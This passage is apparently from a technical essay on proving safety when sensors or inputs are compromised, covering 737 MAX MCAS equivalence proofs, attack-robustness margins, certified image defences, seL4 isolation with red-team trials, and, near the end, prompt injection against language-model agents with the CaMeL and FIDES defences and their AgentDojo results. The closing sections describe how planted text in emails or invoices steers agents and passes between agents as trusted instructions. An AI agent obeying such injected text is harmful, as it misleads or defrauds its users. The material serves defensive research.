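| Uncompromised model: either sensor may be wrong, but not both | Any angle | 3° or 0° |
| Attack on the left sensor, as Xiang and colleagues define attacks | Any angle | Any angle |
| Attack on the left sensor, with the right sensor always correct | Any angle | 3° or 0° |
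| Both sensors always correct | 3° | 3° |

The second row differs from the first because the right sensor can already be wrong in some cycles of the uncompromised model. If the attack makes the left sensor wrong in the same cycle, both could show 20 degrees, and the corrected design would pass that reading to MCAS. Without the attack, the corrected design can never pass 20 degrees to MCAS when the true angle is 3 degrees.

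The corrected design therefore fails the equivalence test, while the original design passes because its uncompromised version could already send MCAS any angle. Both results are the opposite of the published ones.

In the main text, Xiang and colleagues claim equivalence only for `angleₛ`, and that claim is true. If the compromised aircraft passes 20 degrees to MCAS, the uncompromised one could do the same with a true angle of 20 degrees. But this is too weak to support the rest of the proof, because the aircraft's motion depends on the true angle, `angleₚ`. The appendix extends the claim to include `angleₚ`, which makes it false.

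The repair, shown in the third row, is to assume that at most one sensor in total is wrong, whether from a fault or an attack. The corrected design then passes.

Even with this assumption, the original design passes. The proof shows only that an attack on one sensor is no worse than a fault the model already allows. Robust safety means that if the original aircraft is safe with one faulty sensor, it is also safe with one compromised sensor, but the crashes showed that the original aircraft was not safe with one faulty sensor.

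### Starting from two healthy sensors

A more natural comparison starts with both sensors working. The original design then fails, as it should, because a false reading from the left sensor can give MCAS any angle instead of the 3 degrees it would otherwise have received.

But the corrected design also fails. MCAS receives the true angle when the sensors are healthy, but one false reading may cause it to receive 0 instead, which switches it off. At 3 degrees this probably makes no difference, because MCAS would do nothing anyway. Near a stall, however, MCAS pushes the nose down in the healthy aircraft but not in the compromised one. This new behaviour means the two aircraft are not equivalent.

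We can distinguish the two designs by comparing each one under attack with a healthy aircraft in which MCAS may also switch off at any time. When the true angle is 3 degrees, MCAS in this healthy aircraft receives either 3 degrees or 0. The corrected design passes because a false reading from one sensor can only switch MCAS off, but the original design fails because a false reading can also switch it on.

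We can then conclude that *if* the aircraft is safe with correct readings, even when MCAS switches off at any moment, it is also safe when one sensor gives false readings. The proof reduces every possible sequence of false readings to the question of whether the aircraft is safe without MCAS. The proof cannot establish whether it is, but pilots can investigate this by flying the aircraft with MCAS off.

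Whether a false reading can safely switch MCAS off also depends on what "safe" means. The FAA says that the 737 MAX would not meet its requirements without MCAS, because the control column would be too light. Switching MCAS off can therefore violate the safety property if that property is the rule about column feel, but may be harmless if the property is that the crew can continue the flight and land safely.

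### What a proof could have caught

A false reading from one sensor could make MCAS move the stabiliser. Engineers could have shown this in a few lines by comparing that case with one in which both sensors were healthy, long before anyone had a good model of the aircraft's flight.

But Boeing already knew that a false activation was possible. It wrongly thought that pilots would easily deal with one. A failed equivalence proof would not have corrected that judgement, because it shows that a sensor matters but not how much. The attempt might have helped the regulator more, because a short model would have shown the connection from one sensor to the stabiliser on a single page.

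The abstract proof would also have missed the repeated commands, because it doesn't model what MCAS does. A separate proof could have dealt with them, but only if somebody had thought of a suitable property to prove, such as "MCAS never moves the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total before the angle of attack returns to normal". This property is easy to state, and the original software could violate it on the second activation.

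### The certified redesign

The redesign that regulators approved in 2020 is more complicated than the modelled fix. The software allows the two readings to differ by up to 5.5 degrees, rather than requiring an exact match. The FAA says Boeing based this threshold on sensor accuracy and normal differences in airflow. If the readings differ by more than this for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on.

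When the readings are close enough, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result, which starts at zero. Boeing added this step to handle a faulty reading that swings up and down, but it has another useful property that is easy to prove.

The middle of three numbers is never greater than the larger of any two of them. So if the right sensor is correct, the new result cannot exceed the larger of the true angle and the previous result. By induction, it never exceeds the largest true angle so far or zero, whichever is larger. While this step is in use, a false left reading therefore cannot trigger MCAS if the true angle has stayed well below the threshold throughout the flight.

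A false reading can still delay MCAS. If the left sensor reads 5 degrees too low while the true angle climbs steadily from 0 to 12 degrees, the angle the software calculates reaches only 7 degrees. The compromised aircraft is then no longer equivalent to the healthy one, even though the sensors never disagree by enough to switch MCAS off.

The redesign has two further protections in case a false activation still happens. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. The software also limits the total distance MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

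These limits matter most if the computer detects an electrical fault in one sensor, because MCAS then relies on the other sensor alone and cannot cross-check it. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker might disconnect one sensor and falsify the other. MCAS could then make a false command of up to 2.5 degrees, though only once.

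Engineers also found a very unlikely fault inside the flight computer that could move the stabiliser and require the pilots to react in time. Boeing made the aircraft's two flight computers check each other's commands to prevent this. A proof about false sensor readings would not have revealed the fault, because it could occur with both sensors working.

### Testing the aircraft without MCAS

The redesigned system switches MCAS off as its fallback, and an attacker who controls one sensor can force the aircraft into this mode. Boeing had only partly tested the mode before the crashes. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, when pilots flew towards a stall with speed trim (the larger system that includes MCAS) off, they continued for no more than one second after the stick shaker started. The panel recommended that the regulator examine how the aircraft stalls without speed trim.

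After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA ran a much larger set of stall tests, with MCAS on and off. The FAA reports that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules in both cases. FAA pilots also flew the aircraft to confirm that a crew could continue the flight and land safely after a complete failure of MCAS and speed trim. The FAA did about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator testing and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's.

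Boeing relied on analysis instead of flight tests for stalls at the very lowest speeds. An aircraft can stall at those speeds only if it is very light and at low altitude, which is too dangerous to test.

The redesign also had to work for ordinary airline pilots. Four airline crews each flew at least four of seven realistic scenarios in a simulator, without instructions on what to do. In one scenario, a sensor error was small enough to escape detection. In another, the error was 40 degrees, and in a third, a sensor broke off during take-off.

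This was useful for finding confusing alerts and excessive workload, but was too small to measure how often crews fail. Even 16 successful test runs would rule out only failure rates above about 17%, with 95% confidence.

The FAA concluded that a properly trained crew could now manage the same sensor failure "without the need for exceptional skill, alertness or strength". Nobody can write this standard as a formula, and the FAA applied it by watching pilots deal with the failure.

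Pilots were especially important because the redesign did not remove every effect of a false reading. One bad sensor can no longer make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but it can still set off the stick shaker. A proof about motion alone would miss this, just as it would miss the false warning about an overheated cabin. If the list included the stick shaker, the proof would fail, but the failure would not show whether the false warning was dangerous.

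Some foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tested this with six pilots in 42 simulator tests. All of them eventually managed it, but none did so while properly strapped in and paying full attention to the flight. One had to leave the seat. Pulling a wrong breaker could silence the shaker while creating new hazards that were hard to notice. The FAA decided that pilots could fly safely with the false warning and that trying to silence it was riskier.

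## What can be proved when a compromised sensor does have an effect?

Most safety functions depend on their sensors, as the braking car depends on its speed sensor, so a false reading often has an effect. An exact vote among several sensors does not fully solve this, because noisy readings rarely match.

Engineers can still prove limits on the effect. They can bound how far false readings move the system from where it would otherwise go, or calculate the true state from the sensors that still work. For cameras, they can sometimes prove that a false input leaves the software's output unchanged. Only some of these proofs need a formally stated safety property.

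### How much margin an attack removes

In a 2024 paper, Xiang and colleagues measure how much safety margin an attack removes when the attacker can shift a reading only slightly, perhaps because a larger shift would set off an alarm. In one example, a car travelling at 100 km/h must start braking by the time an obstacle is 40 metres away. Without an attack, it starts at 60 metres, which leaves a margin of 20 metres. If an attacker adds 10 metres to the measured distance, the car starts braking when the obstacle is 50 metres away. The margin falls to 10 metres, but the car is still safe. Adding 25 metres would delay braking until 35 metres, which is too late.

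They define the margin in two ways. *Forward safety* is the shortest distance between any state the system can reach and any unsafe state. *Backward safety* is the shortest distance between the permitted starting states and any starting state that could lead to an unsafe one. Robustness is the margin under attack divided by the margin without it. A robustness of 1 means the attack removes none of the margin, and zero or less means the system may no longer be safe.

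The two measures can differ. Suppose a cooling system starts at 100 degrees and must never exceed 105. The temperature rises by one degree a minute while the cooling is off. The controller reads the thermometer at least once a minute and switches on the cooling if the reading is more than 100. With a working thermometer the temperature never exceeds 101, so the forward margin is 4 degrees. If an attacker can shift the reading by 0.3 degrees, the controller may leave the cooling off at 100.3. The temperature can then reach 101.3, so the margin falls to 3.7 degrees and forward robustness is 3.7/4, or 0.925.

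Backward robustness is 1. The system could start as hot as 105 degrees and stay safe, because at that temperature the controller switches on the cooling even if the reading is 0.3 degrees too low.

Xiang and colleagues define these ratios only for systems that have a positive margin without the attack, so an unsafe system cannot count as trivially robust, as the car without brakes did. But the ratios need a formal postcondition, because it defines the unsafe states to which the distance is measured.

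### A bound that needs no postcondition

To estimate the lost margin, Xiang and colleagues compare the two systems directly. The compromised system is within *forward distance* d of the uncompromised one if, for every state the compromised system can reach, the uncompromised system can reach a state no more than d away, measured only over a chosen set of variables H. The definition uses the precondition and H, but not the postcondition.

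For the cooling system, d is 0.3 degrees, so the attack can remove at most 0.3 degrees of margin, whatever the maximum temperature is. In general, if the uncompromised system has a forward margin u, its robustness is at least (u − d)/u.

This could help with requirements that cannot be stated formally, such as the rule that a car must never alarm its passengers. Suppose a proof shows that certain false readings can bring the car at most 1.5 metres further forward than it would normally go. Testers could place the car up to 1.5 metres closer than normal and ask passengers whether they are alarmed. If they never are, and their alarm depends only on distance, those false readings cannot alarm them either. Testers would have to check a slightly larger range of conditions, instead of every possible sequence of false readings.

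The 1.5-metre figure comes from a version of the braking car that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², with control cycles of up to a second. An attacker can shift the speed reading by 1 m/s. The usual controller leaves no safety margin, so this attack makes it unsafe. A more cautious controller adds 2 m/s to every speed reading before deciding whether to accelerate, and the car also starts with more room. Xiang and colleagues calculate that this car stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle without the attack and more than 0.5 metres with it.

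The bound is correct but very loose. In this example, 2d − v² starts above 4, and the controller's rule keeps it above 4 even when the speed reading is 1 m/s too low. The compromised car therefore also stays more than 2 metres away, and the attack does not reduce its margin.

Forward distance is also narrower than H-equivalence. It compares the states that the systems can reach, not whole journeys, so it cannot show that a ride is never jerky. If H contains both distance and speed, the formula combines metres with metres per second, so measuring speed in km/h would change the result.

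### Working out the true state

If the controller can work out the true state despite the false readings, the attack need not affect the controller's behavior. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves when this is possible for linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the control commands. A system is *observable* if its sensor readings over several steps determine its state. If an attacker may control any s sensors, the controller can recover the state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

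Suppose a car is coasting towards an obstacle at 20 m/s and reads its sensors ten times a second. One working distance sensor is enough to make the car observable, because two successive distances also reveal the speed. A speed sensor alone is not enough, because it never reveals how far away the obstacle is. Now give the car two distance sensors and one speed sensor, and let an attacker control one of the three:

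| Time | Distance sensor 1 | Distance sensor 2 | Speed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 64 m | 46 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 62 m | 44 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 60 m | 42 m | 20 m/s |

Either distance sensor could be wrong by 18 metres, and no calculation can determine which. The condition fails because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speed sensor. With a third distance sensor, the car could identify the wrong one. It could also recover its speed if the attacker controlled the speed sensor instead. A vote could not do this because there is only one speed sensor.

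The general argument is similar. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2s of the sensors. Split those 2s sensors into two groups of s. If the car is in the first state, the attacker can make group one report what the second state would produce. If the car is in the second state, the attacker can make group two report what the first state would produce. The full set of readings is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell the states apart.

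Conversely, suppose two different states both explain the readings with at most s false sensors each. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2s sensors as false. The readings from all the other sensors fit both states, so the system is not observable from those sensors alone. It also follows that recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half the sensors.

This argument does not use a safety property. Like the three-sensor vote, a successful recovery could be the first step of an equivalence proof. But recovery needs accurate equations for the car's motion, which the proof for the vote did not need. It also needs readings without noise, since *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the same condition for exact recovery only in the noiseless case.

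### When several states are plausible

When a controller has too few sensors to identify the true state, it can sometimes still find a command that is safe in every state that fits the readings. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that only finitely many states fit if the system stays observable after any s sensors are removed. The car in the table meets this weaker condition, and two states fit its latest readings, one with the obstacle 60 metres away and the other with it 42 metres away.

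Their controller includes a *safety filter*, which changes the intended command as little as possible to keep the system safe. The original braking car had a limit of about 42.8 metres at 20 m/s, so it could safely accelerate if the obstacle were 60 metres away but not if it were 42 metres away. A filter that had to allow for both distances would make the car brake.

Finding all the plausible states can take too long. If any five of 20 sensors may be false, there are 15,504 sets of five to consider. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate a cautious bound on the safety condition without listing every state. This is faster, but the filter may intervene more than necessary. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to nonlinear systems and try it on a simulated vehicle with some compromised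 sensors.

The guarantee holds only while some command is safe in every plausible state. If one state requires hard braking and in another a lorry is close behind, there may be no such command. The filter also needs a formula for the safe states, so it cannot directly enforce a requirement that nobody can state formally.

### Attackers who avoid the alarm

The methods so far assume that some sensors still work. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker control every sensor, but assumes that the attacker wants to avoid an alarm. The alarm compares the readings with a model's predictions and sounds when the difference exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the predictions can keep the difference just below the threshold.

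Stafström and colleagues bound the largest error that a compromised sensor can cause in the estimated state. A bound exists only if the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out without correction. A cabin's temperature returns to normal after a brief burst of heating, but a ship pushed off course does not return to it without correction, so small errors in its estimated position can add up without limit.

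Even in a stable system, the error under attack can exceed the largest error in normal operation. Engineers can set the alarm threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms, but Stafström and colleagues find that their guarantee against errors above the normal maximum then rarely holds. In a simulation, an attack disabled a safety filter that relied on the normal error bound.

Engineers could make the filter allow for the larger error, but it would then intervene more often. They could also lower the threshold and accept some false alarms, or make the estimate depend less on the sensors, which would make it less accurate when the sensors work. The error bound doesn't require a safety property, although a filter that uses the bound does.

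### Combining noisy sensors

Voting can cope with noise if each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value. In 1990, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo proposed a way to combine such ranges. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the combined range runs from the smallest value that lies in at least n − f of the reported ranges to the largest such value.

The true value lies in the range of every working sensor. At least n − f sensors are working, so the combined range must contain the true value. Rushby (2002) checked this proof with the theorem prover PVS in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*.

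Suppose three working speed sensors report 18–20, 19–22 and 19.5–21.5 m/s, and an attacker controls a fourth. If the false range is 21.6–23.6, only the values from 19.5 to 20 lie in at least three ranges, so the combined range is 19.5–20. If the attacker lowers the false range by 0.1 m/s, 21.5 also lies in three ranges, and the combined range widens to 19.5–21.5.

Both results contain the true speed, but Rushby warns that a sudden jump could pass through the controls and jolt the machine. A later method by Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier avoids such jumps but sometimes gives a wider range. In this example, it gives 19.5–21.5 in both cases.

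A controller can plan for the highest speed in the range. With braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s and about 46.2 metres from 21.5 m/s. The attacker can therefore make the car keep an extra 6.2 metres from the obstacle, but cannot make it brake too late.

A proof that the range contains the true speed doesn't need a safety property, but planning for the highest speed requires knowing that higher speeds are more dangerous. For an aircraft close to stalling, the lowest speed would be the dangerous one. If nobody can state the safety property, testers may have to try speeds throughout the range.

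If fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the combined range is no wider than the range of at least one working sensor. This guarantee requires four sensors to tolerate one faulty one, while an exact vote requires three.

### Certified image recognition

Recovering a state requires equations that connect the readings to the physical world, and nobody has such equations for camera images of a busy street. Researchers instead prove that the recognition software gives the same answer when an attacker changes the image in a limited way. If f is the software and x is the original image, they prove that:

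f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that the attacker can make from x

Local robustness assumes an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, whereas in a patch attack the attacker can change the pixels in a small area to any values, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

The formula does not require f(x) to be right, so software that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer *certifiably stable* if the attack cannot change it, and *certifiably robust* if it is also correct. The proof establishes stability, and a person who labels the image decides what is correct. The proof needs no definition of "pedestrian" because, as with robust safety, its conclusion is conditional: if the answer is right without the attack, it is also right with it.

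PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, shows how such a proof can work for patches. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, arranged so that wherever a patch of the assumed size appears, at least one mask hides it completely. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 masks. To certify an image, it runs the software with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If the software labels every version correctly, no patch of the assumed size can change the defence's answer.

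This works because a mask that hides the patch produces the same image whether or not the patch is there, so the software gives the right label whatever second mask we add. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but adding a second mask that hides the patch restores the right one. When the labels disagree, the defence accepts a minority label only if no second mask changes it, a test that only the right label passes.

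Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, propose a faster defence that needs only one round of masks. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Certified accuracy in these results is the share of test images that the software labels correctly and for which the method certifies that no patch can change the answer:

| Defence | Images | Patch, as share of image | Correct without attack | Certified accuracy |
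|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Road signs, 128 × 128 pixels | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Road signs, 128 × 128 pixels | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Road signs, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.4% | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

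Road signs were hard to certify because one mask could hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. Saxena and colleagues could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test with ordinary training on the smaller images. Training the software on masked images helped a lot, but 40% of the larger signs still had no certificate.

An attacker might not be able to fool the software on all of those. When Saxena and colleagues added digital patches, the best defended software labelled 85.7% of signs correctly. But they designed the patches to fool the undefended software, so an attacker who accounted for the defence might do better.

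CertMask's higher figure should be read with some caution. Its masks are arranged so that exactly k of them hide any given patch, and if the labels predicted under different masks disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly k times. An attacker might find a patch that causes the same wrong label under exactly k of the masks that don't hide it and leaves the remaining labels correct. The correct label would then appear more than k times, so the rule as Lyu and colleagues describe it would return the wrong label.

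### Certificates without a correct label

The certification procedure in *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a framework for software that recognises several objects in one image, takes the true label as an input and is used only for evaluation. On the road, the true label is not available. A certified accuracy of 60% therefore estimates how often the defence would protect new signs, provided they resemble the test signs, but it does not show whether the defence would protect the particular sign ahead.

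In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to certify each image as it arrives, even if it already contains a patch. Earlier mask-based methods cannot certify an image whose patch has changed the software's answer. Hiding the patch changes the answer back, so the answers under different masks do not all agree. MRCert looks for a mask after which adding further masks no longer changes the answer, which suggests that the first mask has hidden the patch.

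MRCert reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images with a patch size of 16 pixels. Its guarantee is still about stability, because the theory assumes that the software would have labelled the unpatched image correctly.

Engineers can certify more images if they accept a warning in place of a corrected answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detection method that can certify almost every image the software labels correctly. But a warning has to trigger some other action, so an attacker may be able to force the car into its fallback mode.

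### When a whole sensor is false

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with lidar or radar, and an attacker may control one of these completely. Wang and colleagues describe MMCert as the first certified defence for software that combines several kinds of input. Its guarantee does not cover complete control of a sensor, because it applies only when the attacker changes a limited number of pixels in each input, such as a camera image and a depth image.

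MMCert repeatedly picks a few random pixels from each input, runs the software on them, and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two images of 10,000 pixels each, the method samples 100 from each, and the attacker changes ten in each. About 82% of samples then contain no false pixels. The attack can shift at most 18 percentage points from the leading answer to another, so a lead of slightly more than 36 points guarantees that the answer stays the same, ignoring the small error from using a limited number of samples. If the attacker controls the whole camera, every sample contains false pixels and the guarantee no longer holds.

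*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tests how well detection software works when a whole sensor is missing. Its software scored 0.6737 out of 1 with a camera and lidar, and 0.6448 with lidar alone. With only a camera, the best of the compared methods scored 0.35. A compromised sensor could do more harm than a missing one, because the software may rely on its false readings.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested false inputs and found that attacks on the camera had a strong effect, while attacks on the radar had a fairly limited one. These results cover only the attacks tested, so an untested radar attack could still have a much stronger effect.

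## Does isolating untrusted components work in real systems?

Isolating untrusted components has worked well in the aircraft where engineers have tried it. It also blocks attacks on AI agents that read emails and web pages, but the agents then complete fewer tasks, and false text can still make their answers wrong.

In both cases, a proof or an enforced rule limits what the untrusted part can influence, and people test whether the whole system does its job.

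### What the seL4 proofs cover

Researchers in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. The mission computers of both aircraft run the verified kernel seL4. Proofcraft has since completed further proofs for the kernel.

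On seL4, a program can use memory, a device or another program only if it holds a *capability*, a token that identifies the thing and lists what the program may do with it. Besides the proofs that seL4 follows its specification and protects each program's data, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a proof that no program ever gains more access than the system's access rules predict.

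The proofs assume that the hardware works and that engineers have configured the system correctly. They do not cover information that leaks through timing. They also do not cover the behavior of programs that run on the kernel, so a badly written program with access to the motors could still crash the aircraft.

### Separating the camera from the controls

Each aircraft has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and controls the flight, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the camera and Wi-Fi software run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of the Linux operating system. The engineers assumed that an attacker might control everything inside the virtual machine.

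The camera software can send messages to only one other component, which handles encryption and passes the pictures on to the ground station. Only that component can send commands to the flight computer, and it forwards only commands the ground station has authenticated. The kernel blocks every other route through the mission computer's software. So if the encryption component works, an attacker who controls the camera software cannot use it to send the flight computer a command. This conclusion doesn't require verifying Linux or defining good flying.

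The Little Bird was harder because its mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines. Boeing's engineers first moved the program into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. They then split it into parts and rewrote critical ones in a language that prevents common memory errors. The camera software stayed in its own Linux partition.

In the simplified version of the helicopter that Klein and colleagues describe, the camera also helps with navigation, so a compromised camera partition can send false data to the program that manages the mission. The kernel confines the attacker to that one channel, but the program still has to check the data, as it would to catch any other false sensor reading.

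### What the red team found

DARPA hired professional security testers, called a red team, and gave them the design documents and source code. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team broke into the original quadcopter easily and into the original Little Bird helicopter within an hour. According to Klein and colleagues, the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

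DARPA's case study *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the redesigned Little Bird, and every attempt failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera partition, but they could not get out of it or disrupt anything else.

They tried again during a flight, which Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) dates to 9 February 2017. This time they attacked through the camera software and an infected USB device. They compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the helicopter. DARPA says two test pilots were at the controls, while Klein and colleagues describe an autonomous flight with a safety pilot who never touched the controls.

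The six-week trial does not show how much the kernel contributed, because the engineers had also rewritten much of the software and added new authentication. The trial in which the attackers started inside the camera partition is better evidence for isolation, because they were already past the other defences.

DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition", which is a stronger claim than the proofs support. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. Cofer and colleagues write that nobody had formally verified the operating system on the helicopter's flight computer or most of the tool that assembled the software. The red team, in its final report, described the aircraft as resilient against "most forms of attack".

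### Valid commands that do harm

The HACMS engineers assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one to crash. This is reasonable for a military aircraft, whose operators might want to destroy it. But it means that isolation does not help if an attacker takes over the ground station. The engineers also accepted that an attacker can always jam the radio.

In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) add a runtime monitor that checks each command before a drone's flight software receives it. The monitor is meant to block commands that the drone's communication protocol permits but that harm the drone, such as opening the parachute while climbing. The monitor needs isolation too, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the network software could bypass it.

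In simulation, the monitor detected examples of all three kinds of attack studied. This is fairly weak evidence, because the monitor's rules were written with those attacks in mind. With one popular autopilot, the average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds. With another, it rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds, almost entirely because of the isolation rather than the monitor. The full design also used about 46 megabytes more memory.

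The rules only partly specify which commands are sensible. Somebody has to think of each rule, and a rule can forbid a useful command. Amorim and colleagues note that a skilled operator might open the parachute at a forbidden moment to avoid a head-on crash.

### Newer drone software on seL4

Collins Aerospace is continuing this work in PROVERS, a later DARPA programme. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how the company ran its existing mission software for groups of drones, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission on a real circuit board, and the drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

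This shows that seL4 can host modern mission software, but so far the software has much less protection than the Little Bird had. The main software still sits in one virtual machine, so an attacker who took over part of it could probably reach the rest. Two of the applications did not fit on the single processor core that seL4 was using, so they ran in the simulator instead. The next steps Cofer lists include a firewall, a monitor of the software's behaviour and support for more cores.

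### When the compromised sensor is text

AI agents built on language models read emails, files and web pages that anybody may have written. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when an agent obeys text that it was only supposed to read. The text corresponds to the compromised sensor, because an attacker can write anything in it. The requirement that nobody can state formally is that the agent should give a helpful answer.

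Developers can train a model to resist such text or use filters to detect it, but neither gives a guarantee. Information-flow defences instead restrict what the text can influence, whatever it contains. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their last three emails and send the summary to their manager.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some emails to be sent to their manager. One model sees this request but not the emails, and writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the other model summarise them and sends the summary to the manager. The model that reads the emails cannot take any actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the emails therefore cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from, and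 can check the data against a policy before each action. For example, a policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result.

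FIDES stores untrusted text outside the planning model's context. The planning model can call a second model to process the text, or it can load the text into its own context. If it loads the text, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as a bank transfer.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from the text before choosing what to do. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering a fixed question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, with "yes" or "no". An attacker can then influence one yes-or-no decision but cannot give the planning model new instructions. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their main tests.

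Costa and colleagues proved that this kind of tracking can prevent an agent from directly passing secret data to places where an attacker can see it. The guarantee is weaker than noninterference, because an attacker might still infer something about the secret data from the agent's choice of actions. They considered noninterference too restrictive, since it would block almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

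### What false text can still change

Suppose one of the three emails falsely reports that a project is finished. The agent summarises it faithfully and sends the manager a false summary. The agent took only the actions the user asked for and broke no rule. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could also cause the second model to write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the content of the message to be trusted too, but then the agent could not send summaries of emails from outside.

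If the program contains a choice, false text can also affect which actions the agent takes. For example, if the program pays an invoice whenever one is due, a false invoice can trigger a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering* and tests redundant checks as a partial defence.

This limits which test results carry over. If the program contains no choices and the recipient comes from the user's request, the emails don't affect whether the agent writes to the right person, so tests of this with honest emails also apply to malicious ones. But false text can change the answer's content, and therefore whether the answer is helpful. In the terms used for sensors, the content belongs on the list H, and the equivalence fails.

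### How many tasks the agents lose

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, together with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with an ordinary agent, both running OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
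| Ordinary, policy enforced | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy, but 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent with no policy. The second comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policy grew to 16 points.

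The finding of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues read them and rejected all three. They reject such cases when, for example, the policy permitted the action or the attack changed only the wording of a text. That is a fair way to test the guarantee, but a user might still mind the changed wording.

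### When agents pass messages to each other

Larger systems often have one agent that hands out work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system, because each agent trusts the instructions it receives from the agent above it, including any untrusted text in them. They prove that in any multi-agent system that reads untrusted data, some request can cause untrusted text to be treated as trusted in this way, if the agents are flexible enough to pass on what they read.

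Their remedy, called multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and prevents anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instructions. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, with the additional data policies switched off:

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
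| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

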